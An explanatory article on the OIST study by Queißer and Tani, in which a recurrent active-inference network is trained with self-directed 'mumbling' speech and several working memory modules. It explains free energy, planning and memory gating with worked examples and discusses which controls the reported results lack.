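# The OIST study of inner speech and working memory in AI learning

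## What did the OIST researchers report?

Inner speech is language that people direct at themselves without speaking aloud, such as silently repeating "left, then right, then left again" while following directions. Many psychologists think it helps people think. Jeffrey Queißer and Jun Tani, of the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) in Japan, built a version of it into a small artificial neural network to test whether it would help the network too. They trained the network to produce words for its own use while it did short-term memory tasks, such as regenerating a pattern or reversing its order. With this self-talk and several separate memory stores, the network did better on tasks and material that were not in its training.

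Queißer and Tani call the network's self-directed word output "self-mumbling". The network learned to do this because the researchers put the words into its training data as "mumbling targets", sequences that it had to learn to produce for itself. OIST's announcement, *AI learns better when it talks to itself*, describes this as telling the system to talk to itself a certain number of times. The result therefore concerns what a network gains when its trainers supply the self-talk. It doesn't show whether a network would develop the habit on its own and benefit from it. In the announcement, Queißer emphasizes the training, crediting the improvement to the way the data taught the system to interact with itself, as well as to the system's architecture.

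### The paper and its authors

*Neural Computation* published the OIST paper, *Working Memory and Self-Directed Inner Speech Enhance Multitask Generalization in Active Inference*, online on 22 December 2025, according to SciTechDaily. It appears on pages 28 to 70 of volume 38. Active inference is a theory that an agent chooses actions by inferring the internal states that would lead to a desired outcome. OIST announced the result on 27 January 2026, the date on the illustration that went with the announcement, *Abstract representation of AI "self-mumbling"*.

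Professor Tani leads OIST's Cognitive Neurorobotics Research Unit, where Queißer is a staff scientist. The unit studies embodied cognition, the idea that thinking depends on having a body that acts in the world, mostly by building robots and the recurrent networks that control them. On OIST's *Cognitive Neurorobotics Research Unit (Jun Tani)* page, the unit states its hope of reaching a deeper understanding of human beings "rather than simply creating another smart machine-learning robot". Although Queißer mentions household and agricultural robots as possible uses, the network is primarily a model for studying cognition. The researchers add or remove one component and watch what changes, so the network can be informative without outperforming the best AI systems of 2025 at anything.

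The study was a computer simulation with no human participants and no chatbot. Cohen, in *AI systems learn better when trained with inner speech like humans*, describes a controlled simulation environment, and neither Cohen nor OIST mentions a physical robot, although the unit usually works with robots. Queißer calls the approach "lightweight" and says it can work with sparse data, whereas training for generalisation usually requires very large data sets.

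The experiment directly supports only the claim that one network design did better with self-mumbling and several memory modules than without them, on a few pattern tasks that its designers chose. It did not test the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT, which is what most readers will now take "AI" to mean in OIST's and Cohen's headlines.

### Networks, memory and generalisation

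In a recurrent neural network, each state depends on the previous one, which lets the network process sequences. If it receives the notes C, E and G in order, its final state can differ from the one it would reach after A, E and G. An ordinary feedforward network that receives only the G has no information about the earlier notes.

Neuroscientists use these networks routinely as stand-ins for brain circuits, and Stordeur, in a master's thesis on working memory, singles them out among models of how people recall lists in order. A typical specimen appears in *Exploring neural manifolds across a wide range of intrinsic dimensions*, a 2026 paper in computational neuroscience. It has 256 recurrent units, and apart from a noise term their activity follows one equation:

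τ dr/dt = −r + f(W r + V u + b)

Here r is the list of the units' activities, u is the input from outside, b is a constant background input, and f is a curve that turns a unit's total input into a response. W and V are tables of connection strengths, which training adjusts. The term W r makes the network recurrent, because it feeds the units' present activity into their next state. The constant τ sets how fast activity fades, and in this network it is 100 milliseconds. A unit cut off from its neighbours would lose almost two thirds of any trace of an input within that time, and more than 99 per cent within half a second. To keep a trace for longer, the units have to keep exciting one another in the right pattern, and training has to find connection strengths that produce that pattern. Queißer and Tani's network differs in its details, but this general difficulty helps to explain why a designer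 might add separate memory stores, so that the recurrent part has less to store.

Working memory is the short-term ability to hold information and use or change it. Saying a telephone number backwards takes working memory because the digits have to be remembered while they are reordered, whereas repeating the number in order takes little more than storage. OIST's examples are remembering instructions and doing quick mental arithmetic. In the network, a working memory module, which the announcement calls a "slot", is a separate store that briefly holds one piece of information. Simply Psychology's *Working Memory Model* puts human working memory capacity, which is also small, at around seven items, give or take two, or only a handful of larger chunks.

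A network like this one generalises when it performs correctly on patterns, or combinations of task and pattern, that were absent from its training. A child who has practised addition only on numbers below twenty and then gets 23 + 41 right has generalised. The paper's title refers to *multitask* generalisation, which is harder because a single network has to store several skills in the same connection strengths. What it learns for one task may help with another, but training on a new task may also impair performance on an old one by changing the strengths that the old task relied on.

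Content-agnostic processing means applying the same operation regardless of which items it acts on. Someone who can reverse the list "cat, dog, hen" can reverse "bo, ki, du" just as well, without having heard those syllables before. Generalisation is a score that an experimenter can measure, and content-agnostic processing is one possible explanation of a good score. A network may also get an unseen pattern right because it is similar to several patterns the network practised. To distinguish between these explanations, the experimenter has to test the network on material very different from the training examples, or look inside it and find the operation at work separately from the content.

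### Two ideas from psychology

The Russian psychologist Lev Vygotsky, writing in the 1930s, held that inner speech begins as conversation. Adults direct a small child with instructions and comments, and the Davidson Institute explains that the child gradually takes over both the rules and the use of language to regulate behaviour. Preschool children often talk to themselves out loud while they work at something difficult, which psychologists call private speech, and later this talk becomes silent. OECS, an encyclopedia of cognitive science, describes inner speech on this view as the endpoint of a process in which social exchanges gradually turn inward. The mumbling targets loosely resemble the adult's instructions, since they also come from outside and the learner later produces them for itself. However, a child first learns the words as one side of a dialogue, whereas Queißer and Tani included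 the self-talk directly in the training.

The other idea comes from the British psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch, who in 1974 described working memory as a system with several parts. A central executive directs attention and coordinates the rest. A visuospatial sketchpad holds images and positions, and a phonological loop holds words. The loop has an "inner ear", which keeps a sound for one or two seconds, and an "inner voice", which repeats the sound before it fades. People do this when they mutter a door code to themselves between reading it and typing it. Buchsbaum (2013), in *The role of consciousness in the phonological loop*, attributes the theory's intuitive appeal to this everyday experience of silent rehearsal. *The Role of Inner Speech in Executive Functioning Tasks* notes that theorists have since come to treat inner speech as part of the loop.

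It is less clear how much thinking depends on the loop. In their review *Inner Speech*, Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015) found that verbal working memory seems to matter for keeping the premises of an argument in mind, especially when they arrive one at a time. Yet occupying people's verbal rehearsal with another task generally impairs this kind of reasoning no more than having them tap out a spatial pattern.

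The network only partly resembles the phonological loop in Baddeley and Hitch's model, where repeating words keeps them in memory. On Cohen's account, the network's memory modules store the information, and its self-generated language guides how the network uses it. Self-mumbling would then be closer to the central executive, which directs and coordinates, than to the inner voice that rehearses a door code.

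### The unfamiliar block

The question behind the paper predates the work on self-talk. People with hardly any relevant practice can pick up a mug of a shape they have never seen, and can picture themselves doing it beforehand. Queißer, Jung and colleagues (2021) asked how that is possible in *Emergence of Content-Agnostic Information Processing by a Robot Using Active Inference*. They also had a failure of their own to explain.

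In 2019 the group had trained a robot arm with a camera to stack coloured blocks. The experimenters showed the network a picture of the desired stack, and it had to work out a sequence of movements that would produce it. The network had one visual working memory, which stored images. It planned well in new situations as long as the blocks were familiar. Without being programmed to do so, it also learned to move its visual attention to a block whenever the arm grasped one, while keeping the still background in memory. The group then introduced blocks of the same size and shape in unfamiliar colours. The required movements were the same, but the network could no longer generate the pattern of images and movements for carrying a block from one place to another.

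The group concluded that the network had learned two tasks as one. It had to predict how a block's image changes as the hand moves and remember what the block looks like, and nothing in its design kept these tasks separate. It had learned something closer to "how a red block travels" than to "how a block travels", much like a person who can reverse only the words he has already practised reversing.

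So in the 2021 version they added another visual working memory that can move the picture it stores. It uses an affine transformation, a rule that sends each point p to Ap + t, where the matrix A turns or stretches the picture and the vector t shifts it. For a flat image the rule takes at most six numbers, none of which encodes colour. The recurrent network now only had to learn which numbers to supply at each time step, and the memory applied them to whatever pixels it held. The robot planned significantly better than its predecessor, especially with blocks whose colours and textures it had never learned. Queißer and colleagues attributed the improvement to separating the memory of an image from its transformation. They also cited neurophysiological work suggesting that people store and manipulate images by separable mechanisms, but claimed only partial support from it.

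The word "emergence" in that paper's title describes only part of the result. The network learned to coordinate the new memory with its attention and movements, without being told which store to use for what. But the engineers had built into the memory the ability to shift and rotate any picture, regardless of its content. The robot shows that a network can learn to use a content-agnostic operation that is already available, which is easier than learning the operation from examples.

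Queißer and Tani's later paper studies the same problem using patterns that unfold in time instead of pictures of blocks. The robot only had to stack blocks, but this network performs several tasks, so it has to keep track of which operation to apply as well as what to apply it to. "Rapid task switching and solving unfamiliar problems is something we humans do easily," Queißer says in OIST's announcement, adding that it is much harder for AI. Several memory modules handle storage, much as the extra visual memory did for the robot. The later paper also adds self-mumbling, which according to OIST helped most when the network had to multitask or complete a task with many steps.

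## How does the network predict, remember and plan?

At each step of a task, the network predicts the next values in the pattern it is working on, and it also outputs words during the task. Cohen reproduces the paper's diagram of the design, with a caption that lists a "linguistic layer", three stacked "proprioceptive" layers and additional connections to memory. Proprioception is the sense of where one's own limbs are. The simulated network has no limbs, but it keeps the name from the unit's robots, where a stack of three such layers predicts the angles of an arm's joints.

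The equations below describe the new network's predecessors, chiefly the 2021 robot of Queißer and colleagues, which predicted images and movements but had no language layer. The most similar predecessor that handles language is a robot arm that works from sentences such as "put green on blue", described in Vijayaraghavan, Queißer and colleagues' *Development of Compositionality and Generalization through Interactive Learning of Language and Action* (2024). The details may well differ, but Cohen's account of the new network broadly matches both robots. It has a stack of recurrent layers and separate memory modules, is trained to minimise free energy, and uses active inference when it performs a task.

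### Fast and slow layers

Each of the three layers is a small recurrent network connected to its neighbours. In the 2021 robot, the lowest layer receives the arm's current joint angles and passes signals derived from them upwards, while the higher layers send their activity down as context. The network then uses the lowest layer's activity to predict the next step. The layers shrink from 512 units at the bottom to 256 and then 128, so the top layer can hold only a summary of the activity below it.

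A stack is useful because a task contains things that change at different speeds. When someone copies a drum rhythm, their hands change position several times a second, but the instruction to copy it stays the same until the end. Matsumoto and Tani (2020), in *Goal-Directed Planning for Habituated Agents by Active Inference*, gave each layer of a network its own speed. Every unit in it follows this rule:

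h(t) = (1 − 1/τ) × h(t−1) + (1/τ) × input(t)

Here h is the unit's internal state and t is the step number. The input combines signals from the unit's own layer, the layer above and the latent state, which the next part of this section explains. The time constant τ has the same role as in the previous section's equation for recurrent units, but is now measured in steps. The unit's output is tanh(h), which lies between −1 and 1.

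A fast unit with τ = 2 replaces half of its state at every step, while a slow unit with τ = 20 replaces one twentieth. If both start at 1 and receive no further input, after ten steps the fast unit has 0.001 left and the slow unit 0.60. If their input flips between +1 and −1 at every step, the fast unit soon swings between about +0.33 and −0.33, while the slow unit stays within 0.03 of zero. A slow unit therefore retains information well but follows rapid change poorly, and a fast unit does the reverse.

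The designers choose the time constants, but training determines what each layer represents. If the network gets a two-step fluctuation wrong, training mostly corrects the fast layer's connections, because the slow layer can't change that quickly. Information about the current task has to last from the first step to the last. It would fade in a fast layer unless the layer continually re-created it, so it is easier to keep in the slow layer. Matsumoto and Tani note that in networks of this kind, the higher, slower layers develop more abstract representations of action plans, and the lower ones represent the details of sensation and movement.

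*Predictive processing as a scalable computational principle for embodied multitask intelligence* describes a similar division of labour in a robot that handles a mannequin using a related layered network. The researchers removed each module's contribution in turn to see which parts of the predicted image depended on it. One module followed the visual scene continuously, while the executive module changed markedly at the boundaries between subtasks, for example when the robot began to reach or to move one hand.

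Preset time constants are only one way to get such a division. The layers in the 2021 and 2024 robots consist of long short-term memory (LSTM) units, whose learned gates set how much of the old state is kept at each step, so a unit can be slow at one moment and fast at the next. In the new network, Cohen writes, a clear hierarchy emerged "under optimal conditions", with different layers handling timing, memory and control. If the hierarchy depended on the conditions, fixed time constants can't fully explain it, since they would be the same in every version of the network. The training and the memory modules must also have contributed.

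The language layer is simpler. In the 2024 robot, it is a single layer of LSTM units that produces a sentence of at most five words from a twenty-word vocabulary. Which sentence it produces depends on a short list of numbers called the parametric bias. The rest of the network, which handles images and movements, computes its own estimate of these numbers, and training penalises any difference between the two lists, so the sentence and the movement constrain each other without having to share a single representation. Vijayaraghavan and colleagues wanted this loose link because one sentence can go with many movements. For example, an arm that has to "put red on green" must move differently depending on where the blocks are.

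According to the captions Cohen reproduces, each task in the new study has its own words, which the network generates at the start. The mumbling targets give the language layer more words to produce during the task.

### What free energy measures

The network's predictions depend partly on its latent state, a small set of numbers that it never observes and has to estimate. In the 2021 robot, this is the starting state of the recurrent layers. A recurrent network computes each state from the one before, so the starting state affects everything that follows. Queißer and colleagues say that this starting state can be interpreted as the network's intention or plan. Matsumoto and Tani's network instead receives a new latent state at every step.

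In both cases the network works with a bell curve of possible values, described by a mean and a variance, instead of a single value. It has two such curves. The prior, p, covers the values that the network expects before it takes a particular sequence into account, and the posterior, q, covers the values that it settles on afterwards. Free energy combines the fit of the prediction with the distance between these curves:

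F = prediction error + w × KL(q‖p)

F is the free energy, which the network makes as small as it can. The prediction error measures how far the output lies from the target when the latent state comes from q. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(q/p) with each value weighted by its probability under q. It is zero when the two curves are identical and grows as q moves away from p. The designers choose the weight w, which sets how much a departure from the prior adds to F. Queißer and colleagues write this weight as β, and Matsumoto and Tani call it the meta-prior.

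This is based on a formula from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's free energy principle, which treats the brain as a machine for inferring the causes of its sensations. In that formula, w is 1 and the error term is −E[ln p(X|z)], where X is the observations, z is the latent state, and E is an average over q. The term is small when the latent state makes the actual observations probable. If the observations scatter around the prediction in a bell curve with variance 1, the term equals half the squared difference between target and prediction, plus a constant. For two bell curves with variance 1, KL is half the squared distance between their means.

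Suppose, then, that the target is 0.8 and the prior has mean 0 and variance 1. A latent state that stays at the prior predicts 0.1. Another, with mean 1 and variance 1, predicts 0.5. Leaving out the constants, the sums are these:

| Latent state | Prediction | Error term | KL | F if w = 0.1 | F if w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 1 | 0.5 | 0.045 | 0.5 | 0.095 | 0.545 |
| Mean 0 (the prior) | 0.1 | 0.245 | 0 | 0.245 | 0.245 |

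With w = 0.1, the improvement in prediction outweighs the penalty for departing from the prior, so the first state is the better choice. With w = 1, the penalty is larger than the improvement, so the prior is the better choice even though its prediction is worse. The penalty and the improvement are equal at w = 0.4.

A real network can also settle anywhere in between. Suppose the prediction is 0.1 + 0.4m, where m is the mean of the latent state. This formula agrees with both rows of the table. With w = 0.1, F is smallest when m is about 1.08, which gives a prediction of 0.53. With w = 1, F is smallest when m is 0.24, which gives a prediction of 0.20. Both predictions fall short of the target of 0.8. Reaching it would require a mean of 1.75, which at w = 0.1 would raise F from its minimum of 0.094 to 0.153.

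The network's design allows some avoidable prediction error because the training examples are few and noisy. A latent state that fits one sequence perfectly but lies far from all the others may have captured an accidental feature of that sequence. A penalty for moving away from the prior discourages this kind of memorising.

However, a heavier weight on the prior isn't always the more cautious choice, because the prior itself can change during training. In Matsumoto and Tani's network, only the prior for the first step is fixed. The network learns to compute the prior for every later step from its own previous state. Training can then reduce the divergence by moving the prior towards the posterior, so that the network learns to predict each training sequence in detail. Matsumoto and Tani found that a larger w makes the output more deterministic and tends to make the network overfit, matching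 the training examples too closely to cope with new ones. With an intermediate w, the network generalised sufficiently from limited data.

The 2021 robot also learned its prior, with a single prior shared by all its training sequences, and Queißer and colleagues set the weight at 0.00001. With that weight, the KL of 0.5 in the example would add only five millionths to F. Weights can't be compared directly between networks, because the error term in a robot with a camera covers many pixels and time steps. Still, the fit to the data clearly outweighed the KL term in that design.

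### Training and planning

The network minimises free energy both when it learns and when it acts. It changes its connection weights during training, then keeps them fixed during planning and changes only its latent state.

Cohen describes the new network's training as supervised, meaning the researchers supplied the correct output for each example. For the 2021 robot, the examples were recorded stacking movements that the network had to regenerate. After each attempt, backpropagation works backward through the computation to calculate how much each number contributed to the error, then adjusts each number slightly to lower F. It adjusts the connection weights, which all the sequences share, together with a separate latent state for each sequence.

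In the worked example, the 0.1 and the 0.4 represent connection weights. Training might raise the 0.4 to 0.7, and a latent state with mean 1 would then predict 0.8 exactly. But the same 0.7 would also apply to every other sequence the network has to reproduce. Training keeps the change only if it lowers the total over all the sequences, so the weights tend to capture what the sequences have in common.

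Queißer and colleagues also had to train the robot's network to run on its own predictions for a whole sequence, as planning requires. At each training step, its input was a blend of 90 per cent its own previous prediction and 10 per cent the true value. The network would not have practised this skill if it had received only true values, but using only its own predictions can make learning unstable, especially early on, because each error distorts the next input. A language layer that worked in the same loop would receive its own words back as input, which is one way self-talk could affect what the network does next.

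Once trained, the network can plan. In active inference, an agent can reduce a mismatch between prediction and sensation in two ways. It can revise its beliefs until they fit what it senses, which is perception on this theory, or it can act until what it senses fits the prediction. If the agent predicts something it wants, acting to fulfil the prediction amounts to pursuing a goal. Queißer and colleagues write the quantity used for planning, the expected free energy, almost exactly like the ordinary free energy, except that the error term compares future sensations, which depend on the agent's actions, with the sensations the agent prefers.

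The earlier numbers can illustrate the search. The goal is 0.8, w is 0.1, and the weights are now fixed at 0.1 and 0.4. Planning starts from the prior, so the mean is 0 and the prediction is 0.10. There, F falls at a rate of 0.28 as the mean rises. Raising the mean by 0.28 brings the prediction to 0.21. Two more steps by the same rule bring it to 0.29 and 0.36, and the process levels off at a mean of 1.08 and a prediction of 0.53. The network has found the state that leads closest to the goal among those that are reasonably likely under the prior.

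The 2021 robot's goal was a picture of the finished stack. Its network started from the latent state it had learned as the prior and predicted a sequence of images and movements about a hundred steps long. It then compared the first five predicted steps with what the robot had seen and sensed, compared the last predicted image with the goal picture, and added the weighted KL term to these two errors. Backpropagation carried the combined error back through all the steps and slightly adjusted the starting state for the next round. In each round the network drew sixteen samples from the current posterior and predicted a sequence for each. After fifty rounds, or about 800 predicted sequences, the sample with the lowest error became the plan. A conventional controller then turned the planned joint angles into motor commands.

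The error that drives this search covers only the beginning and end of the sequence. The network fills in the ninety or so steps in between using its connection weights, which store what it learned about how such sequences go. The search doesn't specify the arm's final position either. The network produces the right movements along with the right images because it learned the two together. In effect, it looks for the sequence it would most probably have experienced, given the actual beginning and the desired end.

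Matsumoto and Tani compared this method with an older one that uses a forward model, a network that predicts the result of any motor command. A planner searches for the commands with the best predicted result, but it is liable to pick combinations that were not in the training data, whose results the model predicts badly. An arm with many joints has too many combinations to train the model on all of them. Planning by active inference searches through latent states instead, and the learned prior keeps the search close to familiar movements. This method outperformed the forward model in their simulations.

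The prior acts like a set of habits in this respect. *Goal-Directed Planning by Reinforcement Learning and Active Inference* (Han, Tani and Doya, 2021) takes the comparison literally. Its simulated agent behaves habitually when it draws its latent state from the prior, which it has acquired by trial and reward, and in a goal-directed way when it plans by working out a posterior for the particular goal. The method should struggle with goals that call for something far from all habit, because they have a high KL cost and the weights may contain nothing useful about how to reach them. A network that generalises well by planning must therefore reach new results by familiar means, such as applying a known operation to an unknown pattern.

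Many versions of active inference also include a term that favors actions that would bring information, so an agent may look around before it commits itself. The 2021 formula has no such term, which probably matters little for tasks in which the network receives the whole pattern before it has to respond. OIST's *Annual Report FY2025 Tani Unit* (2026) lists a separate 2025 paper from the unit on planning with information gain.

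The new network gets its goals in words, as the 2024 robot did. That robot's network predicts a sentence at every step of an imagined sequence. To plan, it adjusts its latent states until the predicted sentence matches the instruction. The scheme comes from *Goal-directed Planning and Goal Understanding by Active Inference* (Matsumoto, Ohata and colleagues, 2022). Because the goal applies at every step, it can be a process, such as moving around an object, as well as a final image. A network using this scheme can also infer the goal of a movement it observes.

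Matsumoto and colleagues' model also bases each plan on its best estimate of the current state, which it infers from past observations. A memory task needs something like this. In the new study, Cohen writes, the pattern comes before the language-based goal. By the time the network receives an instruction to reverse the pattern, the pattern is no longer in the input, so a plan can succeed only if the network's current state or one of its memory modules still contains it.

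### How a memory module works

The formulas for the 2021 robot's two picture memories treat every pixel separately and would work just as well on any other list of numbers. They are easier to read without the robot's visual attention, a kind of zoom that enlarges one region of the image. For a pixel in the first module, the rule is then:

M₁(t+1) = (1 − g) × M₁(t) + g × v(t)

M₁ is the stored value, v is the value the network currently predicts for that pixel, and g is a gate, a number between 0 and 1. If M₁ is 0.2 and v is 0.9, a gate of 1 replaces 0.2 with 0.9 (writing), a gate of 0 keeps 0.2 (holding), and a gate of 0.5 blends the two into 0.55.

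Holding a value takes almost no work while the gate is shut, whereas recurrent units have to stay active to preserve a trace. But the gate has to shut tightly, because at g = 0.05 only 36 per cent of the original value remains after twenty steps, and the rest comes from later input.

The second module can also change what it holds:

M₂(t+1) = k × T(M₂(t), a) + (1 − k) × M₁(t−5)

T is the affine transformation from the previous section, and a is the list of numbers that controls it. This robot uses four numbers, a stretch and a shift for each of the two directions of the image. The gate k works the opposite way to g. When k is near 1, the second module keeps its own content and moves it according to the values in a. When k is near 0, it loads a new picture from the first module. A further mask, left out here, lets through only the parts of the first module that have recently changed, so the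 second module receives one block instead of the whole table.

The network loads the first module's content from five steps earlier, a delay that Queißer and colleagues found crucial in preliminary tests. The first module holds only the still parts of the scene, so the image of a block begins to fade from it as the gripper starts to move the block, but is still intact five steps earlier.

The network also reads by blending images. To predict the part of the image it is attending to, it moves the picture from the second module, then mixes it with an image that its recurrent layers generate. It then mixes the result with the background from the first module. Each mixture has its own gates, one for every pixel. Reading doesn't erase anything, so the network can use the same content at many successive steps.

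Queißer and colleagues describe an imagined sequence in which the robot stacks a green block. At first the block is part of the still scene in the first module. At about step 24, when the arm begins to carry the block, its image moves to the second module. For the next sixteen steps, the second module shifts and resizes the image to match the block's changing position and distance from the camera. At about step 40, the block reaches its place, and its image returns to the first module as part of the new background.

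The gates come from the layers that predict images, and the four numbers in a come from the layers that predict the arm's movements. This makes sense because the way a held block shifts in the image depends on how the arm moves. The training data contained no correct values for any of these control signals. Every operation in the memory is smooth enough for backpropagation to pass through it, so training to reduce the error in the final image also adjusts the gates that contributed to it. The control signals all depend on the latent state, so when the network plans a movement by searching for a better latent state, it also searches for a better sequence of memory operations, including what to store and recall.

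The designers did push the network towards using the second module, though. Late in training, they added a penalty that grew with the share of the image that the recurrent layers generated themselves. This favoured the stored picture even where the recurrent layers' version had a smaller error on the training data. The penalty was justified because, in a version without the second module, the recurrent layers gradually turned an unfamiliar block into a familiar colour, a bias that a stored image doesn't have. But it means that the robot relied on its memory partly because of the penalty, and not only because of error correction on the examples.

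The new network's modules may work differently. Cohen reproduces a diagram of the memory connected to the rest of the network, and its caption lists no visual layers, so the control signals presumably come from the proprioceptive layers, the language layer or both. Neither OIST nor Cohen mentions a built-in operation like T. If the modules have none, the network must reverse a pattern through the order in which it writes and reads, which would be stronger evidence of content-agnostic processing than the robot's results.

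In either case, a second module might help because, under the write rule, anything the network writes into a module displaces part of what was there. Some tasks need both the original pattern and a partly finished version of it. With one module, the recurrent layers have to hold one of the two in the same connections that carry out the task. With two modules, the network can keep the original unchanged in one while it builds the new version in the other.

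## What was the network tested on, and what did memory and self-talk change?

In each test, the network received a pattern that unfolded over time, then a goal in words, and had to produce the pattern the goal called for. Cohen describes two kinds of goal: recreating the pattern after a delay and producing it in reverse order. The paper numbers its tasks I, II and III.

This account of the tests is based on OIST's announcement and Cohen's article, which reproduces some of the paper's figure captions. It does not draw on the paper's full text. OIST and Cohen report which networks did better, but they don't give scores or numbers of runs, or say which operation each of the three numerals corresponds to.

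In an invented example, the network receives the values 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, one per step, and then a word that gives the goal. The correct output is 0.5, 0.9, 0.2 if the word is "reverse" and 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 if it is "repeat".

The items wait equally long on average whether the network repeats the pattern or reverses it. Not counting the step that the word takes up, each item waits three steps when the network repeats the pattern. When the network reverses it, the first item waits five steps, the second three and the last one. But a network can repeat a pattern of fixed length by delaying every item by the same amount, whereas to reverse the pattern it has to retrieve the items in a different order from the one in which they arrived.

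### More memory modules

The researchers first varied the number of memory modules. Networks with several modules generalised better than networks with one or none, both at regenerating patterns and at reversing them.

Neither OIST nor Cohen compares one module with none, a comparison that would help explain the result. If the first module brought most of the improvement, some storage outside the network's recurrent layers might be enough. If the improvement came only with the second, the cause would more likely be something that requires two stores, such as keeping the original pattern intact while building the reversed one.

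A network with more modules probably also has more adjustable connections, which can improve performance by themselves. A useful control would be a network with one module and recurrent layers large enough to give it the same number of connections.

### Adding self-talk

The researchers then added the mumbling targets. According to a caption that Cohen reproduces, the targets in task I introduced the network to counting and cardinality. Counting means giving each item one number word in turn. Cardinality is the total number of items. A small child can often recite "one, two, three" over three blocks without being able to say how many there are. In the invented trial, the targets might be "one", "two" and "three" as the values arrive, and then "three" again for the whole pattern.

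Cohen writes that the words the network produces let it guide its behaviour step by step. This requires either the words or the activity of the layer that produces them to influence later steps. Neither Cohen nor OIST says whether the network receives its own words back as input.

Networks trained with the targets performed better than those trained without them, especially at multitasking and on tasks with many steps. Cohen calls the gains from self-talk the biggest in the study, but OIST doesn't rank them against the gains from memory. Cohen also writes that self-talk makes AI learn faster, as does SciTechDaily's *Letting AI Talk to Itself Made It Much Smarter* (2026), but OIST's announcement reports no measurement of learning speed.

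Self-talk could produce a larger gain on long tasks even if it helped each step no more than it did on short tasks. Suppose that a network gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, that self-talk raises this to 98 per cent, and that a trial counts as correct only if every step is right. The share of correct trials would rise from 86 to 94 per cent on a three-step task, and from 36 to 67 per cent on a twenty-step task. These numbers are invented, but the same effect would appear in any test that scores whole sequences.

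The targets make the network produce words during the task, but they also add information to the training examples. A pattern labelled "one, two, three" comes with its items already marked off and numbered, while a network trained on the bare pattern has to learn this structure from the values. The extra labels might therefore improve the recurrent layers during training even if the words did nothing during the test. Researchers could check this by blocking the words in a trained network to see whether its performance falls, or by training a network on meaningless words, using the same number of words for every pattern length. Neither OIST nor Cohen mentions either control.

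Both describe the benefit of self-talk in networks that already had several memory modules, so it is unclear how much self-talk would help a network that had to store everything in its recurrent layers.

### What was new in the tests

What the researchers left out of training determines how strongly the improvements support a claim of generalisation. OIST refers broadly to new situations. Cohen mentions new combinations of tasks, but also makes a stronger claim about "tasks that the system had never seen before".

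If every pattern in the invented trial consists of three values, each chosen from the same four, there are 64 possible patterns and 128 pairs of a pattern with either "repeat" or "reverse". The researchers could leave 0.2, 0.9, 0.5 out of training and test the network on it with both words. Or they could train the network to repeat this pattern but never to reverse it, and then ask for the reversal. A network that passed this second test would have applied a familiar operation to a familiar pattern for the first time.

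A harder test would use patterns of five items after training on patterns of three. A network that had learned to count only to three would have no words for the fourth and fifth items. Counting aloud could help only if other parts of its training had included those words, or if self-talk helped in some way that didn't depend on the particular number.

The network could only guess what to do in a completely new task, because each task in the study has its own identifying words. If "reverse" had never appeared in training, the network would have no way to connect the word with the operation. Cohen's stronger phrase therefore probably refers to new combinations of operations and patterns, rather than operations the network had never practised.

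## Why might self-talk and memory help each other?

According to Cohen, the researchers' explanation is that inner speech helped the network separate content, which the memory modules held, from control, which the words provided. In task I the mumbling targets concerned counting, so the words would mostly mark how far the network had got. "Three" is the right word for the third item whether its value is 0.2 or 0.9, and a module can hold 0.9 without recording when the network will use it.

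### One procedure for many patterns

Suppose a network has stored a pattern of N items, with the first in module 1, the second in module 2 and so on. To repeat the pattern, it reads module k at step k of its answer. To reverse the pattern, it reads module N + 1 − k instead, which for three items gives modules 3, 2 and 1. Neither rule depends on the items' values, so both work for any pattern the modules can hold, which would make the processing content-agnostic.

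The rules also leave the network with little to learn. With two goals and three output steps, the 64 possible patterns in the earlier invented trial make 384 situations in which the network has to produce a value. If it learned a separate response to each, twenty training patterns would cover fewer than a third of them. A network that keeps the items in modules only has to learn which module to read at each step for each goal. That is six choices, and the same twenty patterns give it twenty examples of each. With five items, there are 10,240 situations but only ten choices. Real networks respond similarly to similar inputs, so the actual advantage is smaller, but it would still help to explain how the combined system could manage with sparse data.

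Both rules use k, which the network gets by counting, and the rule for reversal also uses N, the cardinality. A network can start repeating a pattern without N, but if patterns vary in length, it needs N or something equivalent, such as a record of which module it filled last, to start reversing one.

On this account, neither the words nor the modules would achieve much alone. A network that produces "three" at the right moment can't retrieve an item it hasn't stored, and a network with three full modules still has to get the order from somewhere. Adding both should therefore help more than the sum of their separate gains. As a hypothetical example, if a plain network got 40 per cent of new trials right, extra modules alone raised this to 60 and self-talk alone raised it to 45, adding the two gains would give 65. A score of 85 for a network with both would mean that each makes the other more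 useful. OIST and Cohen give no such comparison.

Recurrent layers could in principle keep track of the stage without any words, but choosing a discrete word at each step may stop small errors from building up. Suppose a unit adds 1 for each item, with a random error whose standard deviation is 0.1. After twenty items the accumulated error has a standard deviation of about 0.45, and rounding to the nearest whole number gives the wrong count 26 per cent of the time. If the network instead chooses a number word after each item and counts on from that word, it discards the small error each time, and the chance of a mistake in twenty items drops to about one in 90,000. This works only if later steps use the chosen word itself, because the layer activity behind the word still contains the error.

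The separation is an older idea. In the Leabra architecture, which O'Reilly and colleagues developed from the mid-1990s, a simulated prefrontal cortex keeps information active, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, control when new information replaces it. Queißer and colleagues wrote in 2021 that Leabra explains this gating well, but objected that it has no predictive internal models or processes that unfold in time. Their own robot controlled its memory with gates and a few transformation numbers, and the later network adds words.

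### The evidence from inside the network

Cohen reports a hierarchy in which different layers handle timing, memory and control, and this fits the explanation. If each item of a pattern lasts several steps, the position in the pattern changes more slowly than the values but faster than the goal. Layers that specialise in different speeds will therefore partly separate content from control.

For the same reason, the hierarchy is weak evidence for the role of inner speech. A slow layer may carry the goal simply because it is slow, whether or not the network produces words. A useful test would compare this network with the same one trained without mumbling targets. If the words help to separate the layers' functions, those functions should overlap more in the network trained without them. Cohen reports that inner speech helped to separate the functions but gives no measurements. Queißer and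 colleagues set out to make a similar comparison for the robot, between the internal dynamics that developed with and without the second visual memory.

Researchers often measure such a separation by training a decoder, a small classifier, to predict something from a layer's activity. Here it could predict the place in the pattern and the value of the current item. If a layer handles only control, the decoder should get the place right but predict the value no better than chance (25 per cent with four possible values). A decoder trained on the memory modules should recover the values easily.

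However, a layer can contain information that has no effect on the output. An experimenter could test for an effect by swapping the modules' contents between two trials just before the network answers. Suppose the network is about to reverse 0.2, 0.9, 0.5, and the experimenter replaces the stored items with 0.7, 0.7, 0.2. If the modules hold all the content and the rest of the network holds only the procedure, the answer should be 0.2, 0.7, 0.7. An answer that still contained 0.9 would mean the recurrent layers had kept their own copy of the pattern.

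### Other explanations for the gain

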